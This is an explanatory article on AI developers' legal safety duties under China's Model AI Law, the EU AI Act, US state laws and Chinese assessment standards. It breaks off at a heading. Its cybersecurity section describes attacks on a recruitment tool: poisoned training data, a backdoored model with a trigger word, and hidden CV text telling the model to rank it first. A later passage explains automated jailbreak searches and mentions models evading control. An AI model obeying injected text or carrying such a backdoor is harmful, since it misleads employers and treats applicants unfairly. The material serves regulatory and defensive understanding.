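# Safety duties of AI developers and providers: testing before release, vulnerability disclosure and product suspension

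## The duties and whom they bind

Safety duties are legal obligations on the companies that build and supply artificial intelligence (AI). The companies must test a product before release, look for defects afterwards and repair them, tell users and public authorities what went wrong, and in some cases stop supplying the product until they have removed the danger. The European Union, China, South Korea, Vietnam and the US states of California, New York and Illinois have enacted duties of this kind. Their laws differ in which companies they bind, which system sizes or uses trigger the duties, and when the duties take effect.

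Enacted laws spread these duties over many provisions. The most compact statement of them is in the Model AI Law, an unofficial, non-binding Chinese proposal that sets out nearly all of them in two consecutive articles. A research group of legal scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institute, published version 1.0 in August 2023 as an "expert suggestion draft".

### Articles 33 and 34 of the Model AI Law

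The English text is DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), a translation organised by the consultancy Concordia AI. Article 33 requires developers and providers to test an AI product before they put it into use or on the market, and to keep it safe, stable and true to its intended purpose throughout its life cycle. They must promptly publish good practice, guide users towards safe use, and keep records that allow them to trace an accident to its cause. The article also encourages outsiders to report vulnerabilities (weaknesses that an attacker could exploit). The companies must then repair them in good time, disclose them "appropriately" and help users to protect themselves.

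Article 34 covers what happens when something goes wrong, and it moves information along the supply chain in both directions:

1. Developers and providers monitor for risks and act immediately when they find a defect or vulnerability.
2. If an incident occurs, the developer takes measures and notifies the provider. The provider takes its own measures, tells users, and reports to the authorities how the incident happened, how far it reached, what has been done, what users can do and whom to contact.
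3. A provider whose measures effectively prevent actual harm may choose not to tell users, though the national AI authority can overrule that choice.
4. The provider also notifies the developer, who must immediately evaluate whether the problem arose during research and development.
5. If it did, the developer warns all the other providers, and the product or service stays suspended or offline while the risk remains unresolved.

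Suppose a company that sells a customer-service chatbot discovers that certain questions make it reveal other customers' data. If the developer of the underlying model traces the leak to how it trained the model, step 5 requires the developer to warn every other business that built on the model, including those whose customers have noticed nothing. Under most consumer law, the matter might end with the company that sold the chatbot.

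The wording leaves several points unclear. Neither article sets a deadline in hours or days, only "immediately" and "in a timely manner". The draft defines AI, developers, providers and users, but not "incident", "defect" or "vulnerability". The duty to suspend does not depend on how serious the problem is. Read literally, it would take a product offline for any unresolved risk from the development stage. This would affect almost every general-purpose chatbot, since researchers keep finding inputs that get round their safeguards. The draft also does not make clear who must suspend the product. A developer that supplies its model over the internet can cut off access, but one that has handed over a copy can only ask for it to be suspended. The general penalty clause covers breaches of Articles 34 to 51, which leaves out the testing duty in Article 33. This may be a slip, because other cross-references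 in the penalty chapter also point to the wrong articles.

The group has revised its model law several times. Akin Gump's *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023) records an update of 7 September 2023, and Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024) reports a version 2.0 in April 2024 with more detail on open-source AI and intellectual property. Version 3.0 followed on 28 June 2025. According to Zhou, Cao and colleagues in *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, it keeps the basic structure: permits for AI products on a "negative list", registration for the rest, and separate obligations for developers and providers. It adds a "safe harbour" that limits liability for generative AI, protection for whistleblowers, rights for end users, and tax incentives and other support for small firms. None of the additions they list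 concerns testing, repair or suspension.

### China's official legislation

China has no national AI law. The National People's Congress, the legislature, put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has published no official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official of the state planning agency, told a press conference that the government would speed up work on a "basic, comprehensive" AI law, along with rules for data, computing power, algorithms and important fields of use. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), which reported the remarks, mentions no timetable. The legislature's Standing Committee ended its session three days later. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists new laws on corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctica, and the ratification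 of an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, but no AI law.

No one knows how much of the Model AI Law will survive into an official text. DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* called the link between the two uncertain, but treated the draft as an early sign of how some influential advisers think, because its lead author, Zhou Hui, holds a senior post in the Academy's work on internet law. Other scholars have written competing drafts. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, from a group led by Zhang and Yang, sets out when developers, providers or users are liable for misuse. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China, noted a third model law, from Nanjing University, and Caixin reported another from Zhejiang University in October 2026.

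The delay is at least partly deliberate. In China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), the legal scholars Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin defended regulating particular problems and sectors first and passing a comprehensive law when conditions are right. They argued that risks differ so much between industries that a general law would be too vague to be useful. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, found this pattern in autonomous driving and finance, where local pilot projects came before national standards. A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, reported in Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026), takes the same approach by giving autonomous vehicles their own chapter.

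The general statutes add few duties for now. A new Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law commits the state to supporting AI and strengthening supervision of its risks, but the newsletter AI Safety in China concluded that it creates no new binding obligations for developers. The duties that do bind companies come from narrower rules, above all the Interim Measures on generative AI services, in force since 15 August 2023. In *人工智能的法律探究* (2024), the law firm King & Wood Mallesons (金杜律师事务所) called them China's first dedicated legislation on generative AI. According to the Kobe University scholar 川島 (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, the April 2023 draft imposed heavy controls from development through to service, but the version that seven agencies issued that July left far more room for innovation. The final Measures do not apply to companies that develop generative AI without offering it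 to the public in mainland China.

### Product safety and software security

The duties in Articles 33 and 34 come from two older bodies of law and practice. The two rest on different assumptions, which causes many of the difficulties in AI regulation.

Product safety law developed around physical goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices. It treats the product as finished when it leaves the factory, so the decisive check comes before sale. In the EU, the manufacturer carries out a conformity assessment, sometimes with an outside testing body, to show that the product meets the legal requirements. If a danger is discovered later, the manufacturer stops sales or recalls the goods. The manufacturer is responsible for the product's intended use and for other uses it could foresee. A ladder maker, for example, has to consider people climbing its ladders, but has to consider people using them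 as bridges between buildings only if it could foresee that.

Software security assumes the opposite, that every complex program contains undiscovered weaknesses and that strangers will find many of them. Checks before release are useful but cannot find every weakness, so security depends mainly on how quickly the supplier learns of a weakness and distributes a repair, known as a patch. Weaknesses are usually handled through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the supplier privately and the details become public once a patch is ready or a deadline has passed. Recalls are rarely needed because a supplier can normally repair software where it is installed.

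An AI product fits neither model entirely. A general-purpose chatbot has no single intended purpose to test it against. Its failures often come from tendencies the model acquired in training rather than from code that a programmer can patch, and retraining may remove one tendency and introduce another. A developer cannot recall a model after publishing its trained parameters for anyone to copy. In the recitals, or explanatory preamble, of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU AI Act, legislators accept that what counts as a reasonable correction depends partly on how the provider released the system, and they specifically mention open-source releases.

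The AI Act is mainly a product safety law, but its requirements for high-risk systems cover vulnerability to attack as well as bias and unpredictable behaviour. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is the general law on the security of connected hardware and software. A high-risk AI system that meets that law's essential requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them.

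The two traditions share a word in Chinese, *anquan* (安全), which means both safety (protection from accidents and harmful behaviour) and security (protection from attackers). The translators of the Model AI Law note that they chose "safety", "security" or "safety/security" case by case, according to the meaning they thought the drafters intended. Their choices affect how broad the duties appear in English. Article 33 of the translation requires "security testing" before release, which suggests a search for weaknesses that attackers could exploit, but the Chinese phrase, *anquan ceshi*, could equally mean a test of whether the product is safe. Likewise, the "security defects" that trigger the repair duty in Article 34 may include any dangerous flaw, whether or not an attacker can use it. The same problem recurs when comparing translated Chinese rules with European or American ones.

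### Roles in the supply chain, models and systems

Several organisations are usually involved in a single AI product, and each one's duties depend on its role. The developer designs or trains the AI. The provider supplies it under its own name. The deployer, typically an employer, hospital or public office, uses it in its own work. A downstream provider, which builds its own product on someone else's model, often comes between the original developer and the deployer.

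Legal texts define developers and providers differently. Under the EU AI Act, a company that develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name is the provider, whether or not it charges for it. A deployer or distributor can become the provider of a high-risk system by putting its own name on it or modifying it substantially. The Model AI Law distinguishes developers from providers, and its Chinese definition of a developer covers only those who do nothing beyond research and development. A company that trains a model and also sells access to it would therefore seem to count as a provider. The US state laws place their safety duties largely on the developer of the model.

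The EU AI Act has separate duties for models and systems. A model is the trained mathematical core that turns an input into an output. A system is the product around it, with an interface, instructions, filters and connections to other software. The duties for systems depend mainly on use, so software for selecting job applicants is high-risk even if its technology is simple. The duties for general-purpose models depend on what the model can do, regardless of how people later use it.

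If a firm builds a recruitment tool on another company's language model and sells it to a supermarket chain, the model's developer has the duties of a model provider, the firm has those of a high-risk system provider, and the supermarket chain has those of a deployer. The AI Office, a body within the European Commission, alone supervises general-purpose models, while a national authority would normally supervise the recruitment tool. If the same corporate group had built both the model and the tool, the AI Office would generally supervise the tool as well, under a rule that the European Union widened in 2026. The Office also supervises AI systems embedded in the largest online platforms and search engines.

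### The main laws, their thresholds and dates

Laws on the most capable models must identify them in advance, and most do so by the amount of computation used in training. This is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetical steps. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The threshold in the US state laws is 10^26 FLOP, and most of their duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

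| Law | Actors bound | Threshold | Status in December 2026 | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers; also importers and distributors | Use in a listed sensitive field, or as a safety component of a regulated product | Enacted, not yet applicable | 2 December 2027 (listed fields); 2 August 2028 (regulated products) |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Providers of general-purpose models | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP; the Commission can add or exempt models | In force | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
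| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers, importers and distributors of connected hardware and software | None by size or computation | In force, partly applicable | 11 September 2026 (reporting); 11 December 2027 (most other duties) |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 10^26 FLOP; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | In force | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | As in California | Enacted, not yet applicable | 1 January 2027 |
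| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | As in California | Enacted, not yet applicable | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Businesses that develop AI or offer products and services using it | "High-impact" uses; separate safety duties from 10^26 FLOP | In force | 22 January 2026 |
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | Developers, providers, deployers and users | Duties rise with the system's risk class | In force, with transition periods for existing systems | 1 March 2026 |
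| China, Interim Measures on generative AI | Providers of generative AI services to the public in mainland China | None by size; extra assessment for services able to sway public opinion | In force | 15 August 2023 |
| China, rules on vulnerabilities in network products | Suppliers of hardware and software, network operators, and people who find or publish vulnerabilities | None by size | In force | 1 September 2021 |

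The evaluation organisation METR maintains a comparison of the California, New York, Illinois and EU rules for frontier models, last updated in July 2026. It treats New York's law as close enough to California's to need no separate discussion, except that New York requires a more detailed safety framework and faster incident reports. The two laws became this similar only when New York replaced its original text. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the version that the legislature first passed in 2025 and substitutes a new article. Illinois goes further than either state by requiring an annual independent audit, though the auditor checks whether the developer followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe.

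These thresholds leave gaps. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is subject to the EU's systemic-risk duties but not to any of the three state laws. A start-up with an enormous model and little revenue is exempt from most of California's requirements. The state laws also focus on catastrophe. In California the developer must assess risks of death or injury to more than 50 people, or damage above $1 billion, from causes such as biological weapons, autonomous cyberattacks or a model that evades control. A chatbot that gives one patient lethal advice would not meet that test, nor would a biased recruitment tool. In the EU the recruitment tool will fall under the high-risk rules, but the chatbot will do so only if its purpose puts it in a high-risk category, for instance as a medical device.

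The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is not in the table because it is voluntary. It sets out steps a developer can take to comply with the AI Act. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the code's safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, but the Act still binds it, so it has to demonstrate compliance in another way.

### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

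The most extensive set of duties in the table has also been delayed the longest. When the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, its rules for high-risk systems in listed fields, such as recruitment, credit and education, were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 delayed the first date by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by twelve months, to 2 August 2028. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for the listed fields were due to apply.

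European Union legislators said they delayed the requirements because the systems needed for compliance were not ready. The AI Act states its requirements in general terms, for example that a system must be accurate and robust, and relies on technical standards to make them measurable. Those standards were late, and so was the alternative guidance. Many member states had also been slow to set up the authorities and conformity assessment procedures that providers would depend on. The legislators concluded that keeping the original date would raise costs more than they could justify. They told the Commission to have the supporting measures in place in good time, but the new dates apply whether or not it does.

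Delay has a lasting effect because the high-risk duties do not apply to products already on sale. If a provider has lawfully supplied even one unit of a type of system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that type without meeting the new requirements until the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The terms "unit" and "type" come from product safety law and suit products such as scanners and lifts. Software is often updated every few weeks, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on which updates count as significant.

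AI in machinery is now regulated separately, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery rules by 2 August 2028. The duties on general-purpose models still apply from their original dates. The same regulation also added a rule that, since 2 December 2026, has barred providers from supplying AI systems that foreseeably produce child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of real people without their consent, unless they have reasonable safeguards against it.

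## Testing AI systems before sale or use

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, now postponed to December 2027 and August 2028, require providers to manage risks, test the system, set up a quality management system and complete a conformity assessment before sale. In most of the listed fields, providers carry out this assessment themselves. China already requires many public generative AI services to go through a security assessment. The Chinese standard sets numerical pass marks, while the EU lets providers choose their own.

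### Risk management and test thresholds

The current wording of the risk management rule is in the European Commission's *Article 9*, part of an online edition of the Act that includes the 2026 amendments. The process starts in development and continues throughout the system's life:

1. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
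2. It estimates the risks that may arise in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse.
3. It evaluates any further risks that show up in data collected after sale.
4. It adopts measures against the risks identified in step 1.

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines intended purpose and foreseeable misuse broadly. A system's intended purpose includes whatever the provider claims in its sales material, so a firm that advertises a recruitment tool for every kind of job has to assess it for all of them. Foreseeable misuse includes interaction with other AI systems and predictable human behaviour, such as a manager automatically rejecting everyone below a score that the firm meant as a rough guide.

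The provider must remove or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible. It must then add controls for the risks it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The Act does not set an acceptable level or specify who judges it, so in practice the provider decides, at least until an authority or outside assessor disagrees.

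The wording is unclear about whether the provider must reduce the risks of misuse. Step 4 covers only the risks from intended use, but a later paragraph requires the provider to reduce all the risks it has evaluated. The broader reading makes more sense, since there would be little point in evaluating the risks of misuse and then ignoring them.

Providers can test at any stage of development but must test before sale or first use. They have to choose their metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" beforehand, because a provider that sets the threshold after seeing the results can always pass. The firm might decide, for example, that the recruitment tool may wrongly reject no more than 2% of qualified applicants, and that this rate may differ by no more than half a percentage point between men and women. These figures are invented. The Act sets no figures and requires only that the thresholds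 suit the system's purpose.

The Act distinguishes testing data from the data a provider uses to train or tune the system. Testing data must allow an independent evaluation. If the firm keeps adjusting its tool until it does well on one set of CVs, good results on those CVs are weak evidence of how it will treat new applicants.

A provider may also run a temporary trial in real-world conditions, for example by using the tool to score applications alongside human recruiters. If the trial meets the Act's conditions, it does not count as placing the system on the market. In 2026 the European Union extended this option from the listed fields to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

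Privacy law makes it difficult to test for bias, because a firm can hardly check whether its tool disadvantages an ethnic group without knowing applicants' ethnicity. The Act allows providers to use such sensitive data when strictly necessary and when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data, must not pass it on, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias.

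A downstream provider did not train the model it is testing, so it must have a written agreement with its supplier covering the information and technical access it needs. The Act exempts suppliers of free and open-source components from this rule, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

### Accuracy, robustness and attacks

Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The provider must declare the system's level of accuracy, and the measure it used, in the instructions for use. Buyers can use these declarations to compare two recruitment tools only if both providers used the same measure. The AI Act asks the Commission to encourage common benchmarks but does not require providers to use them.

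Robustness means that the system keeps working when something goes wrong. Providers can achieve it with backups or a fail-safe, such as passing an application to a person when the software cannot read it. Systems that continue to learn after sale also need protection against feedback loops. If a recruitment tool learns from the careers of people it recommended, it may steadily reinforce its original biases.

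The cybersecurity requirement names several kinds of attack that are specific to AI:

| Attack | What the attacker does | Example in a recruitment tool |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulates the training data | Plants records in which people who used a certain phrase were always successful, so that the tool learns to favour the phrase |
| Model poisoning | Tampers with a pre-trained component | Publishes a free language model that behaves normally until a CV contains a trigger word |
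| Adversarial examples, or model evasion | Designs an input that causes a mistake | Hides white text in a CV telling the model to rank it first |
| Confidentiality attacks | Extracts protected information | Gets the tool to reveal details of earlier applicants |

The list ends with "model flaws", which the Act does not define. Providers must take measures against these attacks "where appropriate". The measures can be outside the model, such as a filter that strips hidden text from CVs before the model can follow it. Some weaknesses cannot be addressed this way, and a system that depends on a model with such a weakness may be unable to comply.

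Ordinary tests are a poor measure of how well a model withstands these attacks. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Nolte, Rateike and Finck explain that a model may behave as expected on data resembling its original population but change its output when someone alters the input. Performance may also drop without an attack, for example when a supermarket hires bakers using a tool tested on office workers' CVs. A provider therefore needs separate tests for attacks and for changes in the population.

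### Quality management and the late standards

Testing shows how one version of a system performed at one time. The quality management system in the European Commission's *Article 17* is meant to make the provider work carefully every time. It consists of written policies and procedures on thirteen subjects, including data handling, incident reporting and the responsibilities of managers. The provider must also record which tests it carries out before, during and after development and how often. Small firms can do this on a smaller scale if their systems still provide the same level of protection. Banks can largely rely on their existing governance rules.

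According to the Council of the EU's *Harmonised standards in support of AI Act*, providers that follow one of the Act's harmonised technical standards may presume that their systems meet the requirements that standard covers. Following the standards is voluntary, but providers that do not must show compliance another way.

Only the quality management standard is ready. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published it in July 2026, and their *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard supporting the Act. It became a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation.

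The standard on risk management, prEN 18228, is still a draft. DIN, the German standards institute, gave 11 November 2026 as the deadline for comments. According to the summary in DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. Two competing firms could therefore follow the same standard and accept different error rates.

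The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, is also late. According to CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026), the public enquiry began on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the listed due date of 27 August 2025. The draft covers the attacks named in Article 15 and, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gives objective criteria for deciding whether a defence is adequate. These criteria could help providers more than the risk management standard will, because the Act gives no way to tell whether a defence is good enough.

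To speed up publication, the standards bodies decided in October 2025 to publish delayed standards without the usual formal vote if the public enquiry went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure. When a standard skips the vote, the committee leaves the comments from the enquiry for the next version. Providers get the standard sooner, but it may contain problems that reviewers have already pointed out.

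### When a provider may assess itself

The European Commission's *Article 43* sets different conformity assessment procedures for different products. The main question for a provider is whether it needs a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products.

For most of the listed fields, including recruitment, education and credit, no outsider has to see the test results before the product goes on sale. The provider follows a procedure called "internal control", which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces. The provider checks its own quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and verifies that it developed the AI system as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking, the symbol that also appears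 on toys and electrical goods.

Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, are subject to stricter rules. Their providers may choose internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission can adopt instead. Otherwise they need a notified body. If the rules applied today, every such provider would need one, because the standards on risk management and cybersecurity are not yet final. For systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public supervisory authority replaces the notified body.

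The outside examination follows the European Commission's *Annex VII*. The notified body examines the technical documentation and the quality management system, and continues to monitor the quality management system after approving it. It can ask for more tests, or run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory. It can also get access to the trained model, but only after other reasonable ways of checking compliance have proved insufficient.

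AI in a regulated product goes through that product's assessment procedure. The assessment of a medical device, for example, will include the AI Act's requirements. Under the 2026 amendments, adding a high-risk AI component does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to use an outside assessor. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they apply harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, they can do this only if they have also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for the system. Delays to those standards could therefore create more work for notified bodies, the outside assessors, which have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act.

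Self-assessment creates a conflict of interest, because the firm that decides whether a recruitment tool is ready also chose the thresholds and earns money from selling it. Outside assessment would reduce this conflict, but only if enough assessors understood AI. The Act allows the Commission to require assessment by notified bodies in the other listed fields later, but it must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

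### Changes that require a new assessment

A provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". This means a change after sale or first use that alters the intended purpose, or one that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance with the requirements. If the recruitment firm starts selling its tool for deciding whom to dismiss, it has changed the purpose and needs a new assessment. A new colour scheme would not require one, but replacing the underlying language model with a newer one probably would, unless the firm planned for the replacement or can show that compliance is unaffected.

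There is an exception for systems that continue to learn. The provider can describe future changes in the documentation for the system's first assessment, and changes that fit this description do not count as substantial modifications. The exception suits a tool that adjusts its scores every month within fixed limits. It is less useful for a general-purpose chatbot, whose provider may not know what the next version will be able to do.

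A provider often has to test a change to tell whether it affects compliance, so one that tests little will find fewer reasons to reassess its product. Under the Act, products already on sale lose their exemption if they undergo "significant changes in their designs". The Act defines "substantial modification" but not this phrase, so an update might trigger one rule and not the other.

### The ban on systems that produce sexual abuse images

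The EU's new ban on AI systems that produce sexual abuse images has applied since 2 December 2026. It is in Article 5 of the Act, which lists forbidden practices, and applies whether or not a system is high-risk. Products that were already on sale are not exempt.

The ban covers child sexual abuse material, and realistic images, video or audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A provider may not supply a system intended for producing such material. It also may not supply any other system if all of the following are true:

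- The system's design, training or features make such output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible.
- Users can obtain the output without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent the output and correct misuse that the provider has observed or that others have reported.

A general image generator is therefore legal even if its model could in principle produce a forbidden image. The recitals mention safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and images, and detecting abusive accounts. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. That is a lower standard than the article's "reliably prevent", and courts may have to decide how many failures are acceptable.

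Deployers break the rule only if they use a system in order to make such material, so accidental output is not a violation. The ban on intimate images does not cover cartoonish images or edits that neither increase nudity nor change the sexual activity shown.

The law does not prescribe a test, but a provider can hardly know whether an output is reproducible without trying to produce it. With child sexual abuse material, trying may be a crime. The Act makes an exception where national law offers a "without right" defence, and according to the recitals this includes legitimate red-teaming to check compliance. Testers therefore still depend on the criminal law of the country where they work.

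### China's question banks and filing

China's Interim Measures on generative AI require providers of public services that can influence opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, runs the filing system. The technical document TC260-003, published in February 2024, explains how to carry out the assessment. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, succeeded it on 1 November 2025. The standard is recommended, as "GB/T" indicates, but a provider that ignored it would find it difficult to complete its filing.

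TC260-003 requires at least the following:

| What the provider checks | Size of question bank | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated answers | 2,000 questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | 500 questions | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the service should answer | 500 questions | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |
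| Training data, checked by people | Not applicable | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | Not applicable | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

The provider draws the questions at random from its own banks. The main bank must cover 31 risks in five groups: content contrary to "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in specialised services. It needs at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others. People, keyword searches and a classification model must each check a sample of answers. Some questions are ones the service should answer, including questions about China's political system, history and culture, so that a provider cannot pass by refusing every sensitive topic.

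These numbers make the test easier to verify than the EU's, but they do not make it demanding. A service can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. Because the 90% threshold applies to the whole sample, a service could fail every question on a single risk and still pass. If 50 of the 2,000 questions concerned that risk, about 25 would appear in the sample, fewer than the 100 failures permitted. The provider also writes the questions, so it can choose easy ones.

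The Scholars' Draft, an unofficial proposal for a Chinese AI law by the group led by Zhang and Yang, would extend assessment to all AI products and services but set no pass marks. Article 41 would require developers and providers to check their software and hardware regularly for vulnerabilities, monitor for attacks and keep logs. Their countermeasures would have to be proportionate to the size and probability of the risk, the state of technology and the cost. Article 42 would require them to assess each product before supplying it, covering bias, effects on the public and individuals, ethics review and the adequacy of protective measures. They could do the assessment themselves or hire someone else, but would have to repeat it after significant changes and keep the report for at least three years.

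Article 54 would also require an assessment of "critical AI" at least once a year, prompt repair of any problems, and a report to the authorities. Critical AI includes AI in critical infrastructure, AI with a significant effect on people's life, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above "a certain level" of computing power, parameters and use, which the draft does not specify. The annual assessment would catch problems that develop without any change to the product, for instance when attackers discover a new method.

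### What a pass proves

Suppose a provider runs 1,000 independent tests, chosen at random from the situations the system will meet in use, and sees no failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If the system fails with probability *p*, the chance that it passes all 1,000 tests is (1 − *p*)^1000. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^1000 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

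If a system passes all 1,000 tests, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. With any higher rate, at least 95% of such test runs would have turned up a failure. A perfect result is still compatible with up to about 3,000 failures per million comparable uses. A system that fails 1,000 times per million uses would pass all 1,000 tests about 37% of the time.

Doubling the number of failure-free tests only halves the upper bound on the failure rate. To show with the same confidence that a system fails less than once in a million uses, a provider would need about three million tests without a failure. The same reasoning applies to the Chinese pass mark. A service with 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 could have a true failure rate of almost 12% on questions of that kind.

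The calculation also depends on the tests being independent. A thousand rewordings of one question reveal much less than a thousand different questions. If the provider fixes the failures it finds and reruns the same tests, a perfect score shows mainly that the fixes worked on those questions.

Even the 0.3% bound is unreliable against an attacker, because it applies to inputs drawn at random and an attacker chooses them. A chatbot that gives dangerous instructions in response to one in every 10,000 variants of a request would pass 1,000 random tests about 90% of the time. An attacker with a program that tries 30,000 random variants would have about a 95% chance of finding one that works, and could then reuse or publish it. The chatbot may then fail almost every time someone uses that prompt.

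In red-teaming, testers search for failures as an attacker would. This can find dangerous inputs that random testing would almost certainly miss, but it does not produce a comparable failure rate, because the number of failures found depends on the testers' skill, time and tools. Even if a red team finds nothing, a more skilled or patient attacker may still succeed.

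## Testing the most capable models before release

The EU, California and South Korea already have separate rules in force for the most capable general-purpose models. The EU requires developers to carry out adversarial testing, such as red-teaming. The US state laws mainly require a developer to publish its own safety procedures and follow them. None of these laws requires a developer to get government approval of its test results before releasing a model.

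### Article 55 of the EU AI Act

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, part of an online edition of the Act run by a campaign group. Providers must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing
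- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level
- keep track of serious incidents and report them
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

The article does not name particular tests, set a pass mark or state when the evaluation must take place. The timing comes from a passage in the preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114*, that calls for evaluations "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties. Even so, the article requires providers to assess the risks of placing a model on the market, which they could hardly do if they ran their first tests afterwards.

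There is no harmonised standard for these models yet, so the detail comes from the voluntary Code of Practice.

### How the Code turns testing into a release decision

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code that elaborates on Article 55. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test their models.

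A developer that signs the Code first writes a safety and security framework, which explains how it will assess risks and which risks it will accept. For each new model it then goes through these steps:

1. It identifies the systemic risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. The developer must also look for others, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights.
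2. It writes scenarios showing how each risk could lead to harm, and evaluates the model with methods suited to them. Some of the testing must be open-ended, to find behaviour that nobody predicted.
3. It estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
4. It compares the results with the acceptance criteria in its framework, leaving a safety margin.
5. If the risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards and starts again from step 1.
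6. It sends the AI Office a report explaining why it decided to go ahead.

For the four compulsory risks, the acceptance criteria must include measurable tiers based on what the model can do. For cyberattacks, a developer might define three tiers: the model finds known weaknesses in small programs, breaks into a simulated company network without help, or breaks into a well-defended one. The framework describes the safeguards each tier requires. At least one tier must be beyond the model's current abilities, so that the developer has planned for it before the model gets there.

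The safety margin allows for errors in the assessment. If the model almost reaches the second tier, the developer may have to treat it as if it had, because better tools could soon raise it to that level. The margin must also allow for the possibility that users will get round the safeguards.

The Code does not say how much risk is acceptable. Developers set their own limits and must justify them. They must also approve the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. By then they will probably have most of the test results, so a developer writing its first framework could adjust its limits to fit them.

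### Rules for evaluators

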